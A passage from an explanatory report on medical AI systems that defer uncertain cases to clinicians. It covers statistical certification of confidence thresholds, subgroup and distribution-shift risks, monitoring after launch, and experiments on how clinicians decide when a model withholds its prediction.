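with $z = 1.645$ for one-sided 95% confidence. With no errors this simplifies to $m/(m+z^2)$, which reaches 95% at 52 cases. The method is slightly too generous here, because a model that is right exactly 95% of the time has a 6.9% chance of getting 52 in a row.

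| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed (exact) | Accepted cases needed (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 52 |
| 1 | 93 | 87 |
| 2 | 124 | 118 |
| 3 | 153 | 147 |
| 5 | 208 | 202 |

These are minimums, and a good model can fail at them. A model that is right 98% of the time has only a 30% chance of passing the exact test with 59 accepted cases. With 150 cases the chance is 42%, and with 300 it is 85%. A failed test on a small sample may therefore mean only that the clinic needs more patients. Stricter targets also require more accepted cases. With no errors, the exact method needs 149 to certify 98% and 299 to certify 99%.

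Raising the threshold can make it harder to guarantee a model's accuracy, because fewer cases remain to test. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, calculated the accuracy they could guarantee for classifiers of skin lesions and tumour tissue as more cases were deferred. Beyond a certain point the guaranteed accuracy fell, and moving that point to a higher deferral rate required more labelled images.

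For some models, no realistic sample will be enough to certify a threshold. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on questions about medical images. Almost no thresholds could be certified when up to 10% of accepted answers were allowed to be wrong, and none could be certified at 5%.

### Trying many thresholds on the same patients

Suppose a clinic skips the separate sample, tries 20 thresholds on the same patients and keeps one that passes. If the true share of correct labels is just under 95% at every threshold, each test has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the 20 tests were independent, the chance of at least one pass could reach 64%. The thresholds share most of their accepted cases, so the actual chance is lower, but still more than 5%.

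The clinic can avoid this by testing a single frozen threshold on new patients, or it can make each test stricter. *Learn then Test* (2021) takes a list of thresholds fixed in advance and, for each one, calculates an exact binomial p-value for the hypothesis that the error rate among accepted cases is too high. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of thresholds.

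Yu and colleagues used this method for their capped thresholds in intensive care. They tested 26 values, from 0.50 to 1.00 in steps of 0.02, each at a level of 5%/26, or 0.19%. For a 95% target, that raises the number of error-free cases needed from 59 to 122. The correction was cautious in practice, since the error rate exceeded the cap in at most 0.8% of 1,000 random splits of the patients whose length of stay the model predicted, although the method allowed 5%. But with 500 calibration patients and a cap of 20%, half of the splits produced no usable threshold.

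Other methods test fewer thresholds. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a binary search, which tries about 10 of 1,000 possible thresholds and divides the permitted error among those. For each class of decision, *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) shortlists candidate thresholds using one set of past decisions and tests them on a separate set. If no threshold passes for a class, the system escalates every case in that class.

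These guarantees don't cover how many patients the model will label. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proposes a certificate that covers the error rate on accepted cases and the acceptance rate together, which a clinic could also use to plan how many appointments it needs.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends conformal prediction, which guarantees how often a set of labels contains the right one, to other kinds of error. The clinic chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each patient and a limit $\alpha$ on the average loss. It then uses the lowest threshold at which

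$$\frac{\text{total loss among } n \text{ patients} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 is the next patient's loss in the worst case. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label the clinic accepts and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is 2%, and the clinic has 499 patients. The clinic can then use the lowest threshold at which it accepts no more than 9 wrong labels. Searching all the thresholds is safe here because raising the threshold never increases this loss.

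This guarantee is weaker than a confidence bound in two ways. It holds on average over many possible calibration samples, so a clinic with an unlucky sample can have an error rate above the limit. The limit also applies to errors as a share of all patients, including those deferred to the clinician, so if the model labels 40% of patients, a 2% limit allows 5% of its labels to be wrong.

The accepted-case error rate doesn't fit the method because it can rise when the threshold does, as it did in the table of ten invented cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) rewrites the loss as 1 for an accepted wrong label, 0 for an accepted right one and $\alpha$ for a deferral. The average loss is then at most $\alpha$ exactly when the accepted-case error rate is at most $\alpha$. The total loss can still rise or fall as the threshold goes up, because deferring a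 case with a wrong label lowers its loss from 1 to $\alpha$, while deferring one with a right label raises it from 0 to $\alpha$.

Angelopoulos shows that the guarantee then depends on how stable the threshold is. Let $K$ be the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of patients when the clinic removes one patient from the data. The permitted error rate grows by

$$\frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

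With $\alpha$ at 5%, 500 patients and an average $K$ of 2, this adds 0.8 percentage points. The loss is averaged over all patients, so the extra term should be divided by the coverage to apply to accepted cases. The published result appears to omit this division, which would raise the term to 1.5 points at 50% coverage. If the score ranks patients badly, $K$ can be so large that the guarantee is of little use. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds only as the sample becomes large, which is less reassuring for a clinic with a few hundred patients.

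### A test with three tiers

In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a local certification on 1,605 cases. They built on *READY or Not* (2026), a general procedure for deciding whether an AI system is fit for a particular job. In its trial on 750 clinical-audit cases, two systems differed in their readiness for use although their accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points apart.

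Qiu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters that can run on a hospital's own computer. For most of the cases it questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The software then removes the diagnosis and the reasoning, and asks the same model whether the evidence collected is sufficient for a diagnosis. There are five possible answers, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient", with weights $w_i$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The confidence score is the weighted average

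$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\tilde p_i,$$

where $\tilde p_i$ is the model's probability for answer $i$, corrected for its tendency to prefer some answers even when it gets no evidence at all. If the five probabilities are 0%, 5%, 10%, 35% and 50%, the score is 0.825.

On the acute-care cases, 98.9% of the diagnoses in the half with the highest scores were correct. Ranking the cases by agreement among five complete runs worked equally well but took about five times as much computing. Ranking them by token probability gave 89.8%. When prompted for a probability directly, the model output 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of its replies, so a threshold meant to accept half of the cases fell among many with the same score.

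Before using the system, a hospital sets the threshold at the score that accepts half of its calibration cases. It then tries up to three tiers:

- **Single run:** the hospital accepts diagnoses above the threshold if Wilson's lower bound for the accepted cases is at least 95%.
- **Five runs:** if the single run fails, the hospital applies the same test to the consensus diagnosis of five runs, ranked by how well they agree.
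- **Full deferral:** if that also fails, clinicians review every case.

Using the same patients to set the threshold and calculate the bound does little harm here, although it seems to break the rule about separate samples. The threshold depends only on the scores, not on which cases the model got wrong. When the team instead searched the calibration cases for the threshold with the highest coverage, the system met its target on new cases substantially less often. Testing two tiers gives the system two chances to pass by luck, and correcting for that would raise the minimum from 52 error-free cases to 73.

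The team randomly split each collection into calibration and test cases 200 times and repeated the procedure on each split. The model read each liver case as a complete record in one step.

| Cases | Correct, all cases | Correct, accepted half (single run) | Splits in which the single run passed | Splits with full deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute care (551) | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98% | 1% |
| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 81.5% | 96.7% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
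| Nine groups of specialties (274) | 48.2% | 55.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Liver cancer (181) | 92.3% | 98.9% | 28% | 72% |

Wilson's formula shows why the first two rows differ so much. In the whole acute-care collection, 273 of the 276 accepted diagnoses were correct, which gives a lower bound of 97.3% and passes. For abdominal pain, 290 of 300 were correct, which gives a lower bound of 94.5% and fails, even though the observed share is above 95%. These bounds are only illustrative, because certification used the roughly 150 accepted cases in each calibration set.

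With 150 accepted cases, Wilson's method allows up to three errors. The abdominal cases had ten errors in the accepted half. If each error is equally likely to land in the calibration or the test set, the chance of three or fewer in calibration is about 17%. That is close to the 17.5% of splits that passed, so those passes were probably luck. The five-run tier was correct in 99% of accepted cases and nearly always passed. It used as much computing per patient as 4.5 consultations on average, compared with 1.3 for acute care. In 3.5% of splits, the system passed certification but scored below 95% on the test cases.

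In one patient with gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, the five runs revealed an error that the evidence score missed. The single run diagnosed biliary colic, with a high evidence score of 0.853. The evidence was sufficient, and the other four runs used it to reach the right diagnosis. The score is calculated without the diagnosis, so it can't detect when the diagnosis doesn't follow from the evidence.

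### Why the other cases went to clinicians

The model was not accurate enough on the cross-specialty cases. Nothing came near the 95% target, so the team lowered it to 90%, but in every split the model still deferred every case to the clinician. Larger models raised the share of correct diagnoses in the accepted half to 81% and 86%, still below the target. Five runs reached only 63% on the cases that all five finished. Of the 31 cases that all five runs got wrong, 23 had five different wrong diagnoses. For a patient with tuberculosis of the nervous system, three runs found a positive tuberculosis test in the spinal fluid but still named other diseases.

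Most of the full deferrals on the liver records have a different cause, a small sample. In the full records, 90 of the 91 accepted diagnoses were correct, but each calibration set had only 60 accepted cases. One error among 60 lowers Wilson's bound to 92.9%, so the single run could pass only if the error fell outside the calibration set. With all 91 cases, the bound would have been 95.2%, so a hospital with more patients might have certified the same system.

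The results still warranted caution. The model had to distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma (156 patients) from the rarer intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma (25), but all the accepted patients had hepatocellular carcinoma. Over the full cohort, the model was no more accurate than a rule that searched the radiology reports for the names of cancers. Accuracy in the accepted half fell to 94.5% when the team removed the radiologists' conclusions, and to 84.6% without any imaging reports. Five runs mostly repeated the same errors, and between 98.5% and 100% of splits ended with every patient deferred to the clinician.

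A more lenient bound, with about 84% confidence instead of 95%, would have let some of these failures through. Under that bound, the system passed in 22.5% of the splits without radiologists' conclusions, but it missed the target on the test cases every time.

The small model that made the diagnoses, played the patient and scored the evidence was also the main judge of correctness. Its verdicts matched those of a larger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 548 of the 551 acute-care cases. Even if the three disagreements were all accepted cases that the small model had wrongly passed, the bound would be 95.9%. The abdominal results are less certain because the two models disagreed on 4 of the 100 cases checked, which is nearly as many as the 5% of errors that the target allows. Agreement on the cross-specialty cases was only 86% to 90%, but this hardly matters because the system misses the target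 there by a wide margin. For the liver cases, the reference diagnosis came from pathology. A clinic that runs its own test should have clinicians check at least the accepted cases, because a few misjudged cases can change the result.

### A failing group inside a good average

A threshold can pass a test on all patients combined and still be unsafe for some of them. In this invented example, a clinic tests its AMD program on 900 existing patients and 100 new ones.

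| Patients | Wrong without deferral | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accepted-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already under care (900) | 90 (10%) | 560 | 8 | 1.4% |
| New (100) | 25 (25%) | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All (1,000) | 115 (11.5%) | 600 | 16 | 2.7% |

Overall, 97.3% of accepted labels are right, and Wilson's lower bound is 96.0%, so the threshold meets a 95% target. But for new patients, one accepted label in five is wrong. The program also defers 60% of new patients, compared with 38% of the others, and deferral has widened the accuracy gap between the two groups from 15 percentage points to nearly 19.

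In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in five datasets of images and text. More deferral always improved average accuracy. For the group with the lowest accuracy, it helped less, had mixed effects or reduced accuracy. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

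One of the datasets contained chest X-rays with and without pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently label a patient with untreated fluid as healthy, although that patient most needs the diagnosis. Raising the threshold removes uncertain labels but not confident errors like this one. As the threshold rose, accuracy in the worst group sometimes increased a little and sometimes fell.

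Jones and colleagues had better results with models trained to be about equally accurate in every group before any deferral. With these models, deferral improved accuracy in all the groups. But the training requires knowing each patient's group, and there may be no record of which X-rays show a tube.

Rare diseases have a similar problem. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) examines models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. The main model's average calibration error was only 2.1 points overall, but 49.2 points among patients who had the condition.

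Even a perfectly calibrated model can do badly on the second number. If 8% of patients have a condition and the model gives everyone an 8% chance of having it, its probabilities are calibrated. But it labels every patient who has the condition as "absent" with 92% confidence, and all of those labels are wrong, so the gap is 92 points. The paper calls the gap miscalibration, but much of it may come from the rarity of the conditions and the model's limited ability to recognise them. Ordinary recalibration would not remove that part. Whatever the cause, the danger for a clinic is that people with a rare disease can get a confident wrong label, and a confidence threshold won't send them to a clinician.

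Deferral also made the model worse at separating people with a condition from those without it. The AUROC was 73.9 over all patients, but over accepted patients it averaged 70.5 across thresholds. The error rate can still fall, because at high thresholds nearly everyone accepted may be healthy, which leaves few chances for error. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUROC for accepted patients to 76.4, but the gains were inconsistent across conditions and models, and the ordinary calibration error rose from 2.1 to 4.9 points.

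At the certification stage, the clinic can address this by calculating a separate bound for each important group and each diagnosis, but this takes many more patients. The clinic would have to test about 148 of the new patients in the table to get 59 accepted cases. If new patients are a tenth of all patients, it would need data from nearly 1,500 people, and even then the bound passes only if all 59 labels are right. The clinic could also set a higher threshold for new patients, or defer all of them until it has enough data. Deferring them all protects them from confident errors but makes them wait longer, so the clinic should report deferral rates by group alongside error rates.

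### When the patients change

All of these bounds depend on future patients resembling those in the sample. If the share of new patients at the clinic rises from 10% to 30% and the program works as before within each group, the error rate among accepted cases doubles from 2.7% to 5.4%, and the threshold no longer meets its target.

Qiu and colleagues saw the same effect when they added more patients with the rarer liver cancer, which normally accounts for 10% to 15% of primary liver cancers. Once its share reached about 20%, accuracy in the accepted half was close to or below 95%. In a combined collection where 37% of patients had it, accuracy was 88%.

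Mehrtens and colleagues tested conformal prediction under both kinds of change. They trained tumour classifiers on slides from three hospitals and found that the prediction sets contained the right label at the guaranteed rate on other slides from those hospitals. The guarantee failed on slides from two new hospitals, and on the original hospitals' slides when the team changed the mix of healthy and tumour tissue. For skin lesions, the guarantee held overall even though the sets missed melanoma too often, because they contained the right label more often than required for ordinary moles.

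*Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) also reports many more violations and larger prediction sets at an outside hospital. Larger sets are a useful warning because they can appear before anyone knows the true labels.

Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee in the tumour study. Such a set is easier to collect than it sounds, because the images were small tiles and the whole dataset had only 50 slides. Tiles from one slide resemble each other, so 1,000 of them contain much less information than data from 1,000 patients. A clinic should therefore calculate its sample size in patients. Mehrtens and colleagues also ask whether a hospital with that much labelled data should use it to improve the classifier instead. Even then, the hospital would have to keep some for testing, because a retrained model needs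 a new certificate.

### Monitoring after launch

Yu and colleagues recommend that a hospital first test the system on past records, then run it silently, with staff able to override it, and later audit the outcomes of both accepted and deferred patients. The silent period shows whether the coverage and error rate measured on past records hold for current patients.

After launch, the easiest things to monitor are the share of patients deferred, the distribution of scores, and the mix of ages, referrals and scanners, because none of them requires a diagnosis. If coverage moves from 50% to 65% in a month, something has changed, but it is harder to tell whether the change matters. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on business data from around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90%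 of the time, but after the pandemic began they did so between 12% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. Two standard tests for changed data flagged every task, so they couldn't distinguish the tasks where the prediction sets failed badly from those where they still worked.

The clinic therefore needs true diagnoses, but it normally gets them only for the patients the program defers. Among the accepted patients, a healthy person labelled "AMD" will probably have further tests that reveal the mistake, while someone with early AMD labelled "healthy" may not come back for years. Counting complaints and corrections would therefore underestimate the program's error rate.

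To audit the threshold, the clinic draws a random sample of accepted patients each month, photographs their retinas, and has a specialist grade the images without seeing the machine's label. If the true error rate has risen to 10%, a sample of 20 patients has a 12% chance of containing no errors, compared with 0.2% for a sample of 59.

The clinic can audit some groups of patients more heavily than others if it weights the results by group size. Suppose 900 accepted patients scored well above the threshold and 100 only just reached it. The specialist checks 30 from each group and finds no errors in the first and three in the second. The raw error rate is 3 in 60, or 5%, but the weighted estimate for all accepted patients is (900 × 0% + 100 × 10%)/1,000 = 1%. The clinic can use the same method to run extra checks on "healthy" labels, new patients or rare diagnoses without distorting the overall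 estimate.

Repeated audits increase the chance of wrongly passing a threshold. If the true error rate is just above the limit and the clinic checks a fresh sample every week with a 95% bound, the chance of at least one falsely reassuring result in a year is about 93%. With twelve monthly audits and Bonferroni's correction, each audit needs 107 error-free cases instead of 59 to confirm the 95% target. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses an upper bound on the accepted-case error rate that stays valid however often the clinic checks it, so the clinic can collect evidence continuously and stop once the bound is low enough.

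The clinic should decide before launch what result will stop the program from labelling patients, because the pressure to explain away a bad month will be strongest once staff depend on the program. Qiu and colleagues recommend returning to full deferral or recalibrating when errors or the mix of diseases change. They also warn that a threshold doesn't carry over to another hospital and depends on the wording of the prompt and the model's sampling settings. The clinic should therefore run a new local test after any software update that changes the wording or the settings, even if the supplier calls the update minor.

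## What clinicians do when the model defers

A local test can certify the labels a clinic accepts from the model, but the outcome for deferred patients depends on the clinician. Most simulations, including the tests of CoDoC, assume that clinicians who know the model has deferred decide exactly as they would without it.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulates emergency departments in which a second model hides predictions it classifies as unreliable. The simulation assumes that the doctor then keeps the decision on file. When the first model was more accurate than the doctors, the combined system did better than the doctors alone. Brown and colleagues caution that if a hospital concealed predictions, the effects on doctors' trust and decisions would need to be studied.

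### An experiment with 259 clinicians

An online experiment with 259 clinicians in US hospitals tested the assumption. It used 45 written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three diseases, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to set the reference diagnosis.

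Each clinician assessed three patients without help and then six with a model that scored each disease from 0 to 100. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to use a version that deferred on 28 of the 135 predictions, the ones where the model did worst. The model was right on only about 10% of those 28. The deferring version still showed the patient's scores for other diseases. Before using it, clinicians had to confirm in a quiz that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

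The table gives the results for those 28 predictions. In the treatment rows, a false negative means a patient went without a treatment they needed.

| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives, treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives, treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
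| False positives, diagnosis | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| False negatives, diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Deferral got rid of the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, 31 went without it when clinicians worked alone, and 42 did when the model deferred. That increase is statistically significant, although the drop in overall treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. (The figures don't quite fit together, since error rates of 41% and 42% imply an accuracy of 58% or 59%. The likely reason is that a separate statistical model produced each estimate.)

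For diagnosis, clinicians made fewer false positives than they did alone but more false negatives, though the increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. The accuracy of 62% looks like a full recovery but doesn't show this change in the kind of error. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, led with diagnostic accuracy and reported it as 66%, 56% and 64%. Summaries based on that version therefore have different numbers and can make deferral look almost harmless.

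Under deferral, the rate of missed treatments rose mainly among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, from 30% to 43%. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one, it rose from 35% to 37%. This might be because clinicians learn through practice what a deferral means. But the comparison was exploratory, without significance tests, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

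The clinicians read cases on a screen for a $50 gift card and might be more careful with a real patient. The researchers also used the known answers to decide which predictions to withhold. Without those answers, a real program would withhold some good predictions and show some bad ones, so its overall results would probably be worse.

### Why clinicians missed more

The study offers two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had passed the quiz. Or the diseases with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, so clinicians gave less thought to those with hidden scores.

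The table offers some support for the first explanation. The 28 predictions were mostly wrong, so the model usually gave a low score to patients who had the disease. Clinicians who saw a deferral for these patients missed 42% of the needed treatments, about the same as the 41% missed by clinicians who saw the misleading scores.

Computer-aided detection programs put marks, called prompts, on suspicious areas of a mammogram. In *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) had 39 experienced readers examine mammograms of 60 patients, focusing on cancers that the program had failed to mark. In AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report: CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, Eugenio Alberdi reports that readers were less likely to recall a patient when there were no prompts, whether or not she had cancer. Those readers correctly understood that the program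 had found nothing, but gave this too much weight. Clinicians used to such tools could easily treat a deferral the same way.

Crowding out is also plausible. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a hypothetical radiologist who finds the lesion an AI system flagged, stops searching, and misses a suspicious cluster of calcium deposits in the other breast. It is harder to say whether this happened in the experiment. Treatment accuracy for the diseases with reliable scores rose from 76% to 83%, but good advice would raise accuracy even without crowding out.

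Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without a model), which is a little odd if they read a deferral as "no disease".

An experiment that withheld all three scores for a patient could distinguish between the explanations, because no visible score could crowd out the others. The result would matter for the AMD clinic, where a deferral leaves nothing else on the screen. The clinic has less to worry about if crowding out caused most of the misses, but the woman with the half-empty record is at risk if clinicians find a missing score reassuring.

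### Wildlife photographs and galaxies

Deferral worked better in an earlier experiment where each case had a single answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. The message with the photograph varied:

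| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages in the paper.) Bondi and colleagues suspect that people who saw the deferral notice expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder.

The predictions did more harm than good, even though half of them were right. When people saw only a wrong prediction, their accuracy was 41.9%, which is worse than chance and 8.7 points lower than with no message. A right prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points, because people already tended to agree with the model on the photographs it got right. They also followed the model more often when they were unsure.

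This result may not carry over to clinicians. The participants were mostly amateurs, and the model withheld its whole answer rather than its answer on one disease out of three. Accuracy, the main measure, counts a missed animal and a false alarm equally, so it could have hidden a shift like the one in the hospital experiment. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would hold for other datasets or levels of expertise.

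People's accuracy can also depend on which other cases the model defers. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "not smooth". They correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when 10% of the pictures were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. The pictures came from the same pool each time. People may expect a more even mix and start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, although the analysis behind this idea was exploratory.

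Deferred cases can be an unrepresentative mix in medicine as well. Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When set to defer a tenth of all X-rays, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was as common in the test images as in the training images, roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred X-rays showed it. A radiologist used to seeing it in 3% of X-rays would expect too few cases. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning users that the mix may be uneven.

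### Showing the label with its confidence

Instead of withholding doubtful labels, a clinic could show every label with its confidence and trust clinicians to discount the doubtful ones. But clinicians may rely too much on a machine's advice, a tendency called automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, such as following wrong advice, from errors of omission, such as failing to act because the program gave no prompt. The missed treatments after deferral resemble errors of omission. Withholding a label prevents errors of commission, which can be severe.

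*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a trial reported by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors.

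Wrong advice can also affect treatment when the clinician's diagnosis is right. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees chose the correct category for a breast image but still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of such cases. A clinic that checked only its doctors' diagnoses would miss these changes.

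There is little evidence that showing clinicians a model's confidence protects them from bad advice. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two studies on the subject. In one, clinicians diagnosed better when they could see how certain the model was, but did worse when it appeared highly certain. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

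*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) discusses a study outside medicine by Zhang and colleagues, in which displaying the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low score can give clinicians reason to distrust the label, but it doesn't help them find the right one. The same paper reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

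Showing a model's uncertainty may at least save time. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, each pharmacist checked 100 filled prescriptions alone and 100 with an AI program. For some pharmacists, the program also showed a histogram of its probabilities. A companion paper, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, reports that pharmacists with the histogram were the fastest, except when the program wrongly told them to reject a correct prescription. Pharmacists who used the program without the histogram were slower than when they worked alone.

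### Designing the deferral notice

A clinic that withholds a label must still choose what to tell the clinician. It can explain why the model deferred, show the provisional label, or ask for the clinician's own judgement before showing anything.

Telling the clinician why the model deferred seems useful because the two knowledge limits need different remedies. For the woman with the half-empty record, the notice could list the missing genetic test and diet questionnaire. For the man with the inherited disease, it could state that his record is unlike those the program was trained on, which might prompt the clinician to consider diseases that aren't on the program's list. But some reasons reveal the provisional label. For example, a notice that stages 0 and 2 are nearly tied may keep the clinician from considering stage 4.

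People in the hospital and wildlife experiments weren't told why the model had deferred. Studies of explanations for labels are discouraging. In an earlier study that the University of Michigan reported on, explanations didn't help clinicians notice bad advice. Its first author, Sarah Jabbour, said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence went up. A plain statement that a test is missing may help more, because it is easier to understand than an account of how a network reached its answer.

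Showing the model's provisional label immediately is risky because deferred cases are the ones where the label is least reliable. Bondi and colleagues found that showing it lowered accuracy even when a deferral notice appeared with it.

The model's label may be more useful after the clinician has reached a conclusion. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested this with 20 biomedical researchers who weren't specialists in spinal disorders. These participants judged the 30 spinal MRI reports on which a language model was least certain. If a participant disagreed with the model, the program showed the model's answer with the main reasons for and against the disorder, and the participant could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and they were more likely to change their answer when the model was right.

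The pilot was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the report. The method also couldn't catch errors that the person and the model shared, because the program revealed nothing when they agreed.

A stricter version reveals the machine's answer only when it is likely to be more accurate than the person's first estimate. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large experiment by Noti and Chen in which this approach led to better estimates of defendants' pretrial risk than always showing the machine's score.

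| Choice | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the deferral | Bondi and colleagues; the hospital experiment | Better accuracy on photographs; more missed treatments in patients |
| Give the reason for it | Neither experiment | Unknown |
| Show the provisional label at once | Bondi and colleagues | Lower accuracy |
| Ask for a judgement first, then show the label | Strong and colleagues | Better accuracy, but no comparison group |

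When a model covers several diseases, the clinic could hide all its scores until the clinician has judged each disease, and then show only the reliable ones. This would prevent crowding out at the first judgement and keep the benefit of good advice, but it would take some extra time. The notice could also say "not assessed" next to each withheld disease. Both ideas still need testing. In the experiment, clinicians took a single quiz at the start and had to rate every disease, but these measures were evidently not enough.

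### Adjusting the threshold

The clinic should calculate its threshold from the clinician's error rates after a deferral, which may be higher than the rates without a model. Take the earlier harms of 100 for a missed disease, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for a review, and a clinician who wrongly diagnoses 10% of healthy patients. If $m$ is the share of diseased patients the clinician misses, deferring a patient whose probability of disease is $p$ has an expected loss of

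$$100\,m\,p + 1\,(1-p) + 2.$$

The cut-offs below come from comparing this with the loss from each label. In the hospital experiment, missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, or 11 percentage points. The second row applies the relative increase to the miss rate, and the third applies the absolute increase.

| Miss rate after deferral | Report "no disease" up to | Report "disease" from |
|---|---|---|
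| 10% | 0.033 | 0.37 |
| 13.5% | 0.034 | 0.31 |
| 21% | 0.038 | 0.23 |

If the clinician misses 21% of cases rather than 10%, the upper cut-off drops a lot, but the lower one hardly moves because few patients near it have the disease. For a patient with a 30% chance of disease, the higher miss rate raises the expected loss of deferral from 5.7 to 9.0. Reporting "disease" has an expected loss of 7.0, so at the higher miss rate the clinic should act on the model's label.

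If clinicians made treatment errors at the rates they did in the experiment without a model, deferral would be worthwhile only when the model's output was between 0.082 and 0.108. At their error rates after a deferral, it would never be worthwhile. Clinics should not use these figures directly, because the researchers deliberately selected predictions that were wrong, but the figures show that an extra 11 missed treatments per 100 can determine whether deferral is worthwhile.

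Improving the deferral notice is another remedy besides changing the threshold. For patients with a 20% chance of disease, a notice that reduced the miss rate from 21% to 10% would save 2.2 per deferral, slightly more than the burden of the review.

A clinic could measure the effect of a deferral notice by randomly choosing which deferred cases clinicians receive with the notice and which they receive as ordinary files with no sign of the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 31% to 42%, the comparison would need about 300 patients with the disease in each group, so several clinics may have to pool their data. They would also have to repeat the comparison after a large change in the threshold, because it would change the mix of deferred cases, which could change the clinicians' error rates.

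## Deferral in products used with patients

Most commercial products have simpler deferral rules than the programs in these experiments. How much they can decide without a doctor varies. A patient who tests negative on IDx-DR, a program for diabetic eye disease, can wait a year before the next screening. ChestLink can issue the final report on a normal chest X-ray. In the largest European studies of AI in breast screening, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

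### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

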